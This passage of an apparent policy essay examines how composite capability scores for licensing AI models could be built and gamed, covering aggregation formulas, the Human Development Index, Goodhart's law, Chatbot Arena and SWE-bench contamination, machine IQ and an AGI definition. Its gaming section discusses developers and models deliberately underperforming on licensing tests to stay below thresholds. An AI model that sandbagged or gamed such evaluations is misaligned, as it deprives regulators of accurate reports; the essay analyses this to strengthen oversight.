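Switching to a geometric mean does not solve the problem, because the ranking can depend on whether the agency counts passes or failures, even though both contain the same information. Suppose one model passes 90% of the tasks on one test and 50% on another, and a second model passes 70% and 68%. The geometric means of their pass rates are 67.1 and 69.0, so the second model ranks higher. Their failure rates are 10% and 50% for the first model, and 30% and 32% for the second. The geometric means of these are 22.4 and 31.0, so the first model ranks higher because its failure score is lower.

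Pollution scientists can avoid this difficulty when they know the relative effects of the substances, as with phosphorus and nitrogen. An AI agency would need a similar comparison for hacking and biology, such as an estimate of the harm that each test result makes possible. Without one, it could still set a threshold for each test and require a licence for any model that crosses at least one. This rule works on any scale because the threshold is converted along with the results. It is equivalent to dividing each result by its threshold and taking the maximum, so a composite of this form adds nothing to a list of thresholds.

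### What happened to the Human Development Index

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme changed how it calculates its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The index had been the arithmetic mean of the three. The agency switched to the geometric mean so that higher income could no longer offset poor health at a constant rate.

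Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person each country would need to keep its index unchanged under the new formula if life expectancy fell by one year. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, it was 51 cents a year, less than 0.3% of average income. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's index. In the richest countries, a year of life was worth about $9,000. The highest valuation was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest.

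The geometric mean was largely responsible. It is intended to limit compensation between components, but because it works with proportions, a tiny gain in a component close to zero can offset a large loss elsewhere. The same would happen in a capability score. If a model scores 92 in cyber and 2 in biology, one more point in biology raises that score by half, and the geometric mean of the two stays almost the same even if cyber drops to 61.

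The choice of zero affects this too. The agency sets a lower bound for each component, and Ravallion found that other bounds would have made the valuations less sensitive to the switch. This is a problem because, by Ebert and Welsch's result, the geometric mean is robust to changes of unit but not to changes of zero, and a new lower bound changes the zero.

The journal version, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012), added that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposed an alternative formula with less extreme trade-offs.

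Francisco Rodríguez, who had helped to produce the 2010 report, replied that such trade-offs were irrelevant to the index and that it was incorrect even to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for its constant trade-offs, which are a problem only if trade-offs matter. Ravallion's argument is more convincing, and it would apply even more strongly to a licensing score. A reader of the Human Development Index can treat it as a rough description and ignore the implied trade-offs, but when a developer's model scores just above a legal threshold, those trade-offs have determined the outcome.

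In a later and stronger reply, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) found that the alternative had more sensible trade-offs but the official index ranked countries more sensibly. He traced both faults to particular assumptions in the two formulas and showed how to build an index without them. A regulator who checked only a formula's trade-offs or only its rankings could easily miss a fault that the other check would reveal.

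### When abilities reinforce or replace each other

None of these formulas accounts for how abilities interact. Skill in AI research might make a model's hacking much more dangerous, for example by helping it build better attack tools, while a second test of the same hacking skill adds little to the first. A weighted sum treats both pairs alike. The OECD handbook notes that adding indicators is justified only if the trade-off between any two of them doesn't depend on the values of the others. It cites laboratory experiments in which four acidifying pollutants together harmed plants far more than the sum of their separate effects.

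The Choquet integral drops this requirement. Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, analyse it as a way to model such interactions. It gives a weight to every group of indicators as well as to each one alone. With two indicators, the pair together has a weight of 1, and the formula is:

score = lower result + v × (higher result − lower result)

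Here v is the weight that the higher-scoring indicator has on its own. X has 92 in cyber and 40 in AI research, a gap of 52 points. If the two abilities reinforce each other, each might have a weight of only 0.3 on its own, and X scores 40 + 0.3 × 52 = 55.6. If either ability can replace the other, each might have a weight of 0.8 on its own, and X scores 40 + 0.8 × 52 = 81.6. A weight of 0.5 for each gives the ordinary average, 66. Weights of 0 and 1 give the minimum, 40, and the maximum, 92.

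*BACQ* (2024), a project on testing quantum computers, already uses the method because a weighted sum assumes that its inputs are independent. The drawback is that the method needs many weights. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) gives the number as 2ⁿ − 2 for n indicators, which is 14 for four tests and 1,022 for ten. Practitioners usually allow interactions only between pairs, which cuts the figure for ten tests to 54. Even 54 weights would be hard for an agency to justify in court, since it would struggle to justify ten.

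### The case for compensation

The strongest reason to count moderate results is that many attacks require several skills at once. Suppose a cyber attack succeeds only if the attacker both breaks in and avoids detection, and the two steps are independent. An AI system that breaks in 90% of the time but avoids detection only 10% of the time succeeds in 9% of attempts. A system that manages each step half the time succeeds in 25%. The second system is more dangerous, but an average would score the two equally and a maximum would score the first higher.

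Here the geometric mean gives the right ranking, although it did badly as a hazard trigger. The steps of an attack depend on each other, so weakness at one step limits the whole attack. Separate hazards are independent, and a model that can do terrible damage with computers is dangerous even if it is weak in biology. A sensible composite would therefore multiply the scores for the steps within each type of attack and take the maximum across types. That requires knowing what the steps are and testing each one separately.

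The Choquet integral is of limited help with combinations. Like every average, it lies between the lowest and highest results, so model Y, with 60 in every area, scores 60 whatever the weights. With the reinforcing weights, X scores 55.6, so a trigger at 58 would catch Y, the all-rounder, and miss X, the expert hacker. An agency worried about both could write two conditions, for instance requiring a licence for any model with at least 80 in one hazardous area, or at least 55 in both cyber and AI research. X meets the first condition, Y meets the second, and Z, with 45 in cyber, meets neither.

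The argument from combinations also has a weak point, because users can supply skills the model lacks. In the example of the two attacks, suppose a skilled criminal takes over the task of avoiding detection and succeeds 90% of the time. The first system's success rate rises from 9% to 81%, and the second's only from 25% to 45%, so the system with the peak is again more dangerous. A condition on combinations can therefore supplement a separate line for each hazard, but it can replace those lines only if officials are confident that users will lack the skills the model is missing.

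## How does a composite score invite gaming?

So far, models X, Y and Z have had fixed test results. Once a licence depends on those results, developers have a reason to change them, and the easiest way to do so may leave a model's dangerous abilities unchanged. Changing a score without changing what it should measure is called gaming.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". This general problem became known as Goodhart's law. A related principle from social science, Campbell's law, is that the more officials rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

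### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a situation much like licensing. A regulator can't directly observe the goal it cares about, so it chooses a measure, sets a threshold and sorts cases by which side they fall on. The measure can then fail to track the goal in four ways.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example from model testing |
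|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High results reflect luck as well as ability | The top model out of 50 is probably a little worse than its result |
| Extremal | A relationship that held for ordinary results fails at extreme ones | Above a certain level, coding results mostly show which answers a model has already seen |
| Causal | The regulator's own action breaks the link | An agency publishes practice questions, and results rise because models know the format |
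| Adversarial | Somebody with different aims exploits the measure | A developer trains a model on the test questions |

The regressional form of Goodhart's law occurs even when nobody games the score. Suppose the true abilities of models average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. Luck then accounts for 25/125, or a fifth, of the variance in scores. A model that scores 75 is 25 points above average, but a fifth of that lead is expected to be luck, so its expected ability is 70. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

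The damage from pushing up a measure depends on the size of the gaps between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that if very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure ever higher can worsen results on the goal. Otherwise, the extra effort may be useless.

### Weight divided by cost

The economic model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) predicts which part of a composite developers will try to change, which Goodhart's law doesn't. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer pays for measured results. The worker puts more effort into each task until the extra pay only just makes up for the extra effort.

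"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" uses teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores as its main example. Critics feared that these teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and writing. A footnote describes a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating. If workers can shift effort freely between two tasks and the employer can measure only one, any reward for that one draws effort away from the other. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in the model is a fixed wage, with no reward for measured results.

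Each additional point on a test raises the composite by that test's weight. A developer that wants a higher composite therefore gains the most per dollar by improving the test with the highest ratio of weight to cost per point. The table combines the cyber-heavy weights with invented costs.

| Test | Weight | Cost per point | Composite points per $1 million | Cost of two more composite points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
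| Cyber | 0.4 | $4 million | 0.10 | $20 million |
| Biology | 0.2 | $5 million | 0.04 | $50 million |
| AI research | 0.2 | $10 million | 0.02 | $100 million |
| Office work | 0.2 | $0.5 million | 0.40 | $5 million |

The developer will spend its money on office work first, even though cyber has twice the weight. As the easy gains run out, it will switch to cyber once a point in office work costs more than $2 million. The developer's incentive therefore depends on costs as well as weights, and the lawmakers who set the weights don't control those costs and may not know them.

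The cheapest way to raise the composite score may not make the model any more capable. If training on leaked questions raises the biology result by one point per $100,000, each $1 million spent this way adds two composite points, five times as many as the same money spent on office work.

### Pressure in both directions

Developers will try to raise their score if they need a high one to release a model, and to keep it down if a high one obliges them to apply for a licence. Both pressures exist in other industries. Transplant centres that need good survival figures have a reason to turn away risky patients. Chipmakers, by contrast, have designed products to fit just under American export limits, and some banks shrink their balance sheets at the end of the year, when regulators measure them.

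A small drop in one result can be enough to remove the duty to get a licence. With equal weights, model Y scores exactly 60, the lowest composite that requires a licence. If its office-work result falls by five points, its composite becomes (60 + 60 + 60 + 55) / 4 = 58.75, and it no longer needs one, though its cyber ability is unchanged. Even model X, the expert hacker, could fall below 60 under the weights that favour cyber. Losing 13 points in office work would lower its composite from 62.4 to 59.8, with its cyber score still at 92.

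A developer could lower its model's composite score by cutting back on training for office work. The test result would be accurate, but the developer would still have gamed a score that was supposed to measure danger. It would also lose money, because customers pay for office work. It would lose less if the model did badly only in the test. This kind of deliberate underperformance is hard to rule out, because a model that does badly on a task may still be able to do it.

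In some versions of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer would ideally penalise high measured results to push effort towards something else. But if workers can lower their results without losing anything, the best the employer can do may be to offer no incentive at all, even with perfect measurements. A licensing duty also penalises high results, so it works badly if developers can lower theirs without losing anything.

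The aggregation rule also affects how a developer can game the score. If the score is an average, the developer can get below the threshold by giving up points on whichever test matters least to it. If the rule uses the maximum or a separate threshold for each hazard, the developer has to lower every result that is above the threshold, including the one for the dangerous capability. It could still make the model underperform on that test, but sacrificing a harmless skill would no longer help.

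### What happened on Chatbot Arena

Published evidence about AI models mostly concerns raising scores rather than lowering them, since high scores help to sell the models. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023 and is now called Arena. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators then use the votes to estimate a strength π for each model with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

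*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited 243 models from 42 developers, using data on two million of these contests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. The paper found that some developers could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

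Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but reported conflicting figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Their live experiment is more informative. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

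"The Leaderboard Illusion" also tested whether data from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard helps developers train for it. The researchers trained three copies of a model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, then compared them with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

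Arena disputed much of this, replying that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, that an AI judge, not human voters, had graded ArenaHard, and that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a developer exploits noise when it publishes the best of many results.

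Arena's better argument was that votes cast after a model's release gradually remove the bias. It estimated the remaining gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates a larger gain, 32 to 56 points for the best of 27 versions, based on a sample of 4,676 contests. Even 11 points could matter to a developer close to a legal threshold, and a one-time licensing test has no later votes to correct the bias.

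The operators also defended private testing in principle. In a statement that The Decoder quoted, they wrote that if it helps developers suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". The argument also has some force for licensing. A developer that tests 27 versions and releases the one with the best safeguards has done something useful, provided that a fresh test of that version confirms the result.

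With Llama 4, however, people voted on a version that differed from the one Meta released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena has since tightened its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began limiting repeated prompts more strictly in July 2025. In September, it began filtering out suspicious voters and marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions privately, but if a score appears before a model's public release, they must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

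These changes deal with some of the problems. However, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) used older Arena votes and still found rankings of this type highly vulnerable to manipulation.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

A test can also lose its value without anyone trying to cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model has to fix a fault in the code, and automated tests check the fix. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed many that were unclear or unfair. It became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers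 to do the same.

One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes for using different function names from the original. Others checked for features not in the problem description.

The other reason was contamination, meaning models had seen test material during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

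Together, these faults produce the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The flawed problems identified in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published result had reached 80.9%. When scores are this close to that limit, a higher one may reflect more exposure to the answers rather than more skill.

None of this proves misconduct, because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls widespread intentional misconduct hard, if not impossible, to prove. A licensing agency would also struggle to prove intent, so a rule that punished only deliberate contamination would rarely apply.

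Combining many benchmarks offers some protection, since leaked answers to one test have only a limited effect on the total. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that this training makes its model the best on each of them. On a suite of 24 tests with 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tests if the leaderboard used the ordinary average and 22 if it used win rates. Win rates are therefore harder to game in this way, although adding a new model can change the order of the others, as Zhang and Hardt showed.

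Reaching a legal threshold can be much easier than ranking first. A model whose average across 24 tests is two points below the threshold needs 48 more points in total, and it could get them by gaining 24 points on each of two tests.

### Secret questions, new tests and outside checks

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for developers to raise a score by training on the answers. It doesn't stop a model from underperforming, because a model can fail a question it has never seen. The questions may also not stay secret for long. Singh and colleagues note that developers who run their own models for Arena can collect all the prompts users send to those models. To keep its questions secret, an agency would have to run the models on computers the developer can't monitor.

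Agencies could also replace the questions regularly, but this too works only against inflated scores, and the new questions may be flawed. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because their tests accepted incomplete fixes, and withdrew the recommendation. A licensing agency that had followed the original advice would have had to replace its test twice. Each replacement also changes what a score of 60 means, so someone has to recalibrate the threshold.

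Outside testers with enough access and time can resist pressure to push scores up or down. To guard against inflated scores, they can choose which version to test, record every attempt and prevent the developer from reporting only the best one. To guard against scores that are too low, they can try different instructions and tools, or train the model further, to find out what it can do at its best. But they need a reason to try hard, and a testing company that depends on developers for its next contract has little to gain from finding a dangerous ability that the developer would prefer not to report.

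Random audits after release would also help catch both inflated and deliberately lowered scores. Officials could check that the public model is the one they tested, which would have exposed the Llama 4 substitution, and retest it without warning. If it did much better in ordinary use than in the licensing test, they would have grounds to investigate. Whether audits deter evasion depends on the penalty. Suppose avoiding a licence is worth $50 million to a developer, officials audit one model in ten, and an audit always detects evasion. The penalty must exceed $500 million to make evasion unprofitable. If audits detect only half of cases, it must exceed $1 billion.

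Officials could go further and keep the weights and the threshold secret, as the American government does with its threshold for covered models. Secrecy also gives some protection against deliberately low scores, because a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't aim just below it. But developers would learn something about the threshold from each official decision, so large developers with many models would work it out sooner than small ones.

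Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI discovered the faults in both coding benchmarks because its engineers could read the problems, the tests and the original fixes. If a classified test had the same faults, a developer could lose months of sales over a badly written question and have no way to prove the question was wrong. Favouritism would also be harder to spot, as Conner warned.

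An agency could limit this drawback by publishing the weights and the licensing threshold, keeping only the current questions secret, and releasing each set of questions when it introduces the next. Independent reviewers could inspect the current set and hear appeals. But developers would then know exactly how many points they had to lose to avoid needing a licence, so the agency would have to rely on outside testers and audits to catch any who deliberately lowered their scores.

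## What did earlier machine intelligence quotients measure?

Engineers began giving machines a single intelligence score decades before anyone proposed licensing AI models. No permit depended on these early scores, so manufacturers had little reason to game them, and most of the scores' faults come from the choice of tests and weights. Schools and employers have used human IQ tests because a person's score helps predict other results, such as exam grades. Before an agency could rely on a machine's score, it would need similar evidence that the score helps predict results outside the test.

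### Washing machines and power plants

The term "machine intelligence quotient" (MIQ) comes from engineers who worked on fuzzy logic, a way of programming controllers with degrees such as "fairly dirty" instead of yes or no. Improbable Research's *Taking the MIQ to new levels* dates the term to 1995 or earlier and points to an introduction by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. In 1998, Zeungnam Bien and two colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology measured the MIQ of a washing machine in a study sponsored by the manufacturer LG.

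For a later version, Bien, Bang and colleagues (2002), in *Machine intelligence quotient*, surveyed products that people already called intelligent and extracted four common constructs, each made up of several variables. They built two models from these, each with three dimensions, and used two kinds of fuzzy integral to turn a machine's position into one number. One was the Choquet integral, which gives weights to groups of indicators as well as to single ones. The other was the Sugeno integral, which uses only minimums and maximums. With two indicators on a scale from 0 to 1, and v as the weight of the higher-scoring one on its own, the Sugeno formula is:

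score = max(lower result, min(higher result, v))

Suppose a washing machine scores 0.9 for adapting to its load and 0.4 for diagnosing its own faults, and v is 0.6. The Choquet integral gives 0.7 and the Sugeno integral gives 0.6. The Sugeno result would still be 0.6 if the machine had scored only 0.6 for adapting, so this rule can ignore part of a high score. A more basic problem is that the constructs came from products with a reputation for intelligence, so a high MIQ mainly showed that a machine resembled those products.

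Other researchers used the same name for something quite different. Ozkul and Genc (2011), in *Development of Cost Adjusted MIQ Concept for Measuring Intelligence Value of Systems*, adopted a version that an earlier team had applied to a nuclear power plant:

MIQ = CIQ − HIQ

CIQ is the total difficulty of the tasks that the operator and the controller perform between them. HIQ is the operator's share, including the effort of reading displays and entering commands. If the tasks involved in heating a house have a total difficulty of 10, and the owner of an old boiler does 8 of that by lighting the pilot, opening the valves and watching the temperature, the boiler's MIQ is the remaining 2. A modern boiler leaves the owner only the thermostat, which accounts for 1, so its MIQ is 9, even though both boilers keep the house equally warm. This MIQ measures how much work a machine saves its operator,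 and even a machine without a processor can have one. Ozkul and Genc call it objective, although users estimate the difficulty of each task.

They offered their MIQ to help buyers, who could divide a system's cost by the value they placed on its intelligence. This is a very different task from predicting accidents or misuse. Fifteen years after the washing machine study, Improbable Research asked which machine should count as 100 and found that the industry still had no standard MIQ test, so a regulator would have had no agreed number to act on.

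### Search engines and six-year-olds

Liu and Shi (2015) used people as the reference point in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*. They gave the same test to 50 search engines and to people aged 6, 12 and 18. The test had 15 subtests in four categories. Twenty psychologists set the weights by the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in rounds and can revise them. The table shows how many points each category contributed to the total.

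| Category | Maximum | Google | Age 6 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in questions as text, sound or pictures | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mastering knowledge | 20 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 17 |
| Innovating | 60 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Expressing answers as text, sound or pictures | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 26.5 | 55.5 | 97 |

Google came first among the search engines, but it earned almost half of its points by accepting the question "1+1=?" in three formats and answering in text. The innovation questions included picking the odd one out and telling a story about a rainbow, a panda and a hunter. A search engine got points for a question only if the correct answer appeared in its first result within three minutes. Under this rule, every engine in the published results scored zero for innovation, so the category did not affect their ranking even though it carried 60% of the stated weight.

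The ranking of Google below the six-year-olds was fairly robust. Google would have overtaken them only if the weight on knowledge had risen from 20% to about 54%, with the other categories keeping their proportions. The human data are more doubtful. Liu and Shi report testing 50 people in each age group, yet all the published group results are multiples of 25, which would almost never happen with averages of 50 people. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (2015), from the same project, mentions only three human subjects. It also gives Google a "relative IQ" of 102.13. This means only that Google beat the average of a group made up almost entirely of search engines, though readers used to human IQ scores could take it to mean that Google performed like an average adult.

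Google's score had risen to 47.28 by 2016, according to *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017). Its Chinese competitor Baidu scored 32.92 and Apple's assistant Siri scored 23.94. For comparison with people, the paper still used the 2014 results. By then the team had a bank of 600 questions but drew only four for each subtest, so one more correct answer in an innovation subtest adds three points, which was Google's whole lead over Baidu in 2014.

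Liu and colleagues also sorted systems into seven grades using yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a system can share knowledge with others. AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a world champion at Go, was in the third grade, along with home computers and mobile phones.

A second paper, *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017), split the score by purpose. The General IQ compares machines with people. The Service IQ measures how well a product serves its user, including whether it obeys the law and protects people in danger. The Value IQ divides the Service IQ by the selling price, so a shop can double it by halving the price. Separating general ability from safe service was sensible, but the revised General IQ also included points for identifying enemies and disguising true intentions, so a system could make up for poor translation by being good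 at deception.

*Modeling of Characteristics on Artificial Intelligence IQ Test* (Fangyao Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2019), which Shi co-wrote, called the project's own expert weights "very subjective". It replaced them with weights based on phrases in published research. For example, if a source called an ability a "core capability" of AI, the link between that ability and AI counted as "high". This method cut the weight of innovation from 60% to about 38%. With the new weights, Google's 2014 answers would have scored about 40 instead of 26.5, and the six-year-olds would have scored about 67. Somebody still had to choose the sources and decide which phrases meant "high", although the paper describes the method as objective.

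The IQs were poor predictors of later progress. Liu and Shi concluded that machines were improving quickly at arithmetic and general knowledge but slowly at innovation, although a single round of tests can't measure the rate of improvement. By 2023, language models could write the panda story on request. Feng Liu and colleagues presented the IQ as a way to assess the threat from AI, but a search engine's score on these questions is very little evidence of the harm it could do. No regulator seems to have acted on the IQ.

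### Universal intelligence and the choice of machine

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to do without human tests and expert panels altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence as its performance across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ is the sum over all environments. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10.

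With infinitely many environments, equal positive weights would make the total infinite, so some environments have to count more than others. Legg and Hutter favoured the simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection is persuasive because a good rule for choosing between explanations isn't automatically a good rule for deciding which achievements matter. A realistic simulation of a hospital's computer network might take millions of bits to describe, so its weight would be practically zero, even though a regulator would care far more about the network than about a simple game.

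The formula also doesn't specify the reference machine, the idealised computer whose language the programs are written in, and a program's length depends on that choice. Changing the machine alters all lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists can often ignore, but it can still reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, and agent B earns the reverse. On one machine, the maze takes 3 bits and the card game 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. A then scores 0.116 across the two environments and B scores 0.039. On a machine where the card game takes 3 bits and the maze 6, A scores 0.039 and B scores 0.116.

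Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer could run, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the highest possible value. The shortest program on that machine simulates a world that withholds all further reward from any agent that departs from the chosen behaviour. That world gets nearly all the weight, so even an agent that does nothing can score near the maximum. Theorists could agree to use only simple, natural machines, but they would still be choosing the weights indirectly when they decided what makes a machine natural.

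No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs as test environments and estimated the agent's score from its results on them. If each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a program, simpler environments appear more often and the results need no separate weighting. But a particular 30-bit program then comes up only about once in a billion draws. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, consider the method impractical at larger scales for this reason. They note that a related approximation by other researchers used 100,000 environments, most of which meant little individually, so the results didn't show what an agent was good or bad at.

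Pereyda and Holder's own quotient places existing tests in a space according to their complexity and how much they differ. The score is the volume the tests enclose, scaled by the system's performance. Two nearly identical cyber benchmarks would add little volume, so an area would not gain weight just because it has more tests. To measure complexity, however, the builder must choose a baseline system, and Pereyda and Holder warn that a bad choice could make the results highly inaccurate. So far they have applied the method only to simple domains.

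None of this work gives an agency a score for a commercial model or evidence that such a score predicts harm. Universal intelligence has mostly served as a theoretical ideal.

### The ten abilities of an educated adult

The most prominent recent attempt again drew on human tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its categories come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups mental abilities by how strongly people's scores on different tests correlate. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. The table gives the published results in percentage points.

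| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading" because a system could score 90% while storing no long-term memories, which they compare to amnesia. Fourati objected to the averaging for the same reason. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile, and they call their weights one of many possible configurations.

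Weighting the ten abilities equally still produces odd weights for the skills within them. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while transcribing speech is worth four. These weights may be defensible in a broad survey of human abilities, but an agency concerned about cyber attacks would be unlikely to choose them.

The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, and GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a proof in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's new public model, produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. On this scale, the internal model could score no higher in mathematics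 than GPT-5, so a trigger meant to catch exceptional abilities can't rely on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that workarounds, such as using a very long working memory to make up for missing long-term storage, create an illusion of generality. They call these workarounds "capability contortions." Their wariness is reasonable when defining general intelligence but could be a mistake in a hazard test, because an attack does the same damage whether the model remembered the stolen passwords or kept them in a file.

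Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015) point out in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* that developers can write a program specifically to pass an IQ test without giving it any wider ability. Human tests are also designed for people, and a score of 100 marks the average of a human population. People's abilities tend to go together, so a short test can indicate abilities it doesn't test. The same inference is risky for machines, since GPT-5, for example, gets full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage.

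*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the AGI definition credit for fixing its ten areas in advance, so nobody can drop the ones where a favoured model does badly. But it finds the definition unclear on whether success with prompting is enough. Such testing details can greatly affect scores. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society.

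*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition's ten areas leave out six physical or sensory abilities, including touch and movement, from the list of 16 on which the definition draws. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded them deliberately, to measure the mind and not the body.

Hendrycks and colleagues' test has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available, which keeps the test from going out of date. But different graders may publish different totals, and a legal threshold would need graders who reliably agree. The test's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. A month later, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman made a similar claim. AGI Society pointed out that neither named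 a definition or a test.

The score has been more useful for research planning. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* uses the missing points to judge which gaps routine engineering could close and which would take a breakthrough. No authority appears to have based a legal duty on the score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict automation or economic effects, and they do not present it as a measure of danger. They define "Pandemic AI", which can create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can attack critical infrastructure, separately from AGI. They state that such systems may arrive before or after AGI, which implies that a model scoring far below 100% could already be able to start a pandemic.

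## Can a statistical capability index avoid choosing weights?

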